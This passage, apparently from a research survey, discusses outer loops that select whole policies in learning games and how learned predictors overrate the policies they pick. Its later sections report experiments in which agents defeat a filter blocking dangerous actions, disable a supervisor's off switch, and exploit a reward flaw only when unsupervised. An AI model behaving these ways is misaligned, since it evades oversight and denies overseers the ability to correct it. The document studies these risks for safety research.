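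### What the outer loop can change

An outer loop that can set only the learning rate has little power over a short-sighted learner. In the prisoner's dilemma against a past self, REINFORCE pushes towards defection at any learning rate. Ignoring sampling noise, an agent that starts at 50% cooperation will still cooperate about 25% of the time after 1,000 steps with a rate of 0.01, but only 0.2% of the time with a rate of 1. Selection on reward would favour the slowest learner, so it could preserve cooperation for a while but not create it. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT is more powerful than most outer loops because it copies the parameters themselves many times in one run.

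Comparisons by Lu and colleagues show the benefit of letting the outer loop choose more than the agent's initial policy. A baseline that chooses only the initial policy, then updates it with ordinary gradient steps, earned −1.25 against a naive learner, while M-FOS, which also chooses every later policy, earned −0.51.

The initial policy can still determine the outcome. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. LOLA usually commits to driving straight after its first update. M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve and averaged −0.94. When the outer loop could also choose the first policy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

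The form of an update rule limits what it can learn. For the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule that multiplies each part of an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. Training drove the multipliers to about 1, which makes the rule plain REINFORCE. The outer loop still scored whole lifetimes, but adjusting the multipliers had not produced a way to shape the opponent.

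### Real outcomes and a model's predictions

All these outer loops scored policies in the agent's actual environment, with the real opponent or predictor present. This requires no model of the predictor, but it takes many trials. To compare them in self-play, Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS on 256,000 lifetimes of the prisoner's dilemma and M-FOS on about 2.8 million. Training on that many lifetimes is practical only with simulated opponents.

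Scoring policies with a learned predictor avoids most of those trials, but favours policies that the model overrates. Suppose the policies' true values and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Of 1,000 policies, the one that the model scores highest will appear about 4.6 better than average but actually be about 2.3 better. A perfect model would have found one that was 3.2 better. Rerunning the same model on the winner repeats the error, whereas a second real trial would show whether luck had inflated the first result.

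Selection among whole policies is immune to errors in the model's slope, but it favors policies whose reward the model overestimates. A wide search can therefore find errors that gradient ascent would miss. Suppose a model of the Newcomb game matches a perfect forecaster everywhere except near q = 0.31, where it wrongly predicts a full box. Gradient ascent from q = 0.5 moves up to q = 1 and never reaches the error. A search over policies spaced 0.01 apart will test q = 0.31, predict a reward of 13.45 and choose it over one-boxing, although the policy actually earns 6.55.

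Agents do find such errors in practice. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions. A sensible compromise is to use the model to generate a short list of policies, then choose among them with real trials. Bian and Xie's solver similarly used its neural network only for suggestions.

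### Reasons for and against such selection

The case for selecting among whole policies is that the predictor's response to a policy is one of the policy's consequences. An agent that ignores this response can do badly by everyone's standards, as the language models did when they settled for hares in the stag hunt. Some systems are also meant to shift the data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, whose warnings turn out false when they help drivers avoid crashes.

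Langlois and Everitt tested agents in a small gridworld where moving onto a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. The evolutionary method avoided the bottle because it was sensitive to how the environment would treat the agent. Q-learning drank because its equations assume that its future actions will be carried out as chosen. In a second gridworld, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. The sensitivity that was useful in the first gridworld was dangerous here, because it led the evolutionary method to disable the switch, while Q-learning left it alone.

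In a third task, which gives the strongest reason for caution, the agent can do a job in reality or in a simulation, and in both it can either complete the job or exploit a flaw in the reward. Before the real job, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation and aborts if it exploits the flaw there. In all 100 runs, the evolutionary method learned to complete the job in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earns 2.7 on average, compared with 1.8 for completing the job in both. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable because the supervisor can see from its failure that the reward is flawed.

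Selecting policies for their influence over learners raises a similar concern. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that opponents could exploit language-model agents that keep training on their interactions, even without access to the agents' weights. Khan and colleagues say that shaping could help or harm society. The measured payoffs support both possibilities, and whether the opponent gained depended more on the game than on the method.

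Designers who don't want an agent to influence its predictor could penalise changes in the predictor's behaviour, but this would also discourage legitimate changes, such as a reader changing their mind after a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to leave the agent with no incentive to cause or prevent such changes. This approach is fragile if it relies on a short-sighted learner, because adding an outer loop can bring the incentive back. People can also run the outer loop by hand, as when a company retrains its recommender every month and keeps whichever whole policy has held its users' attention best.
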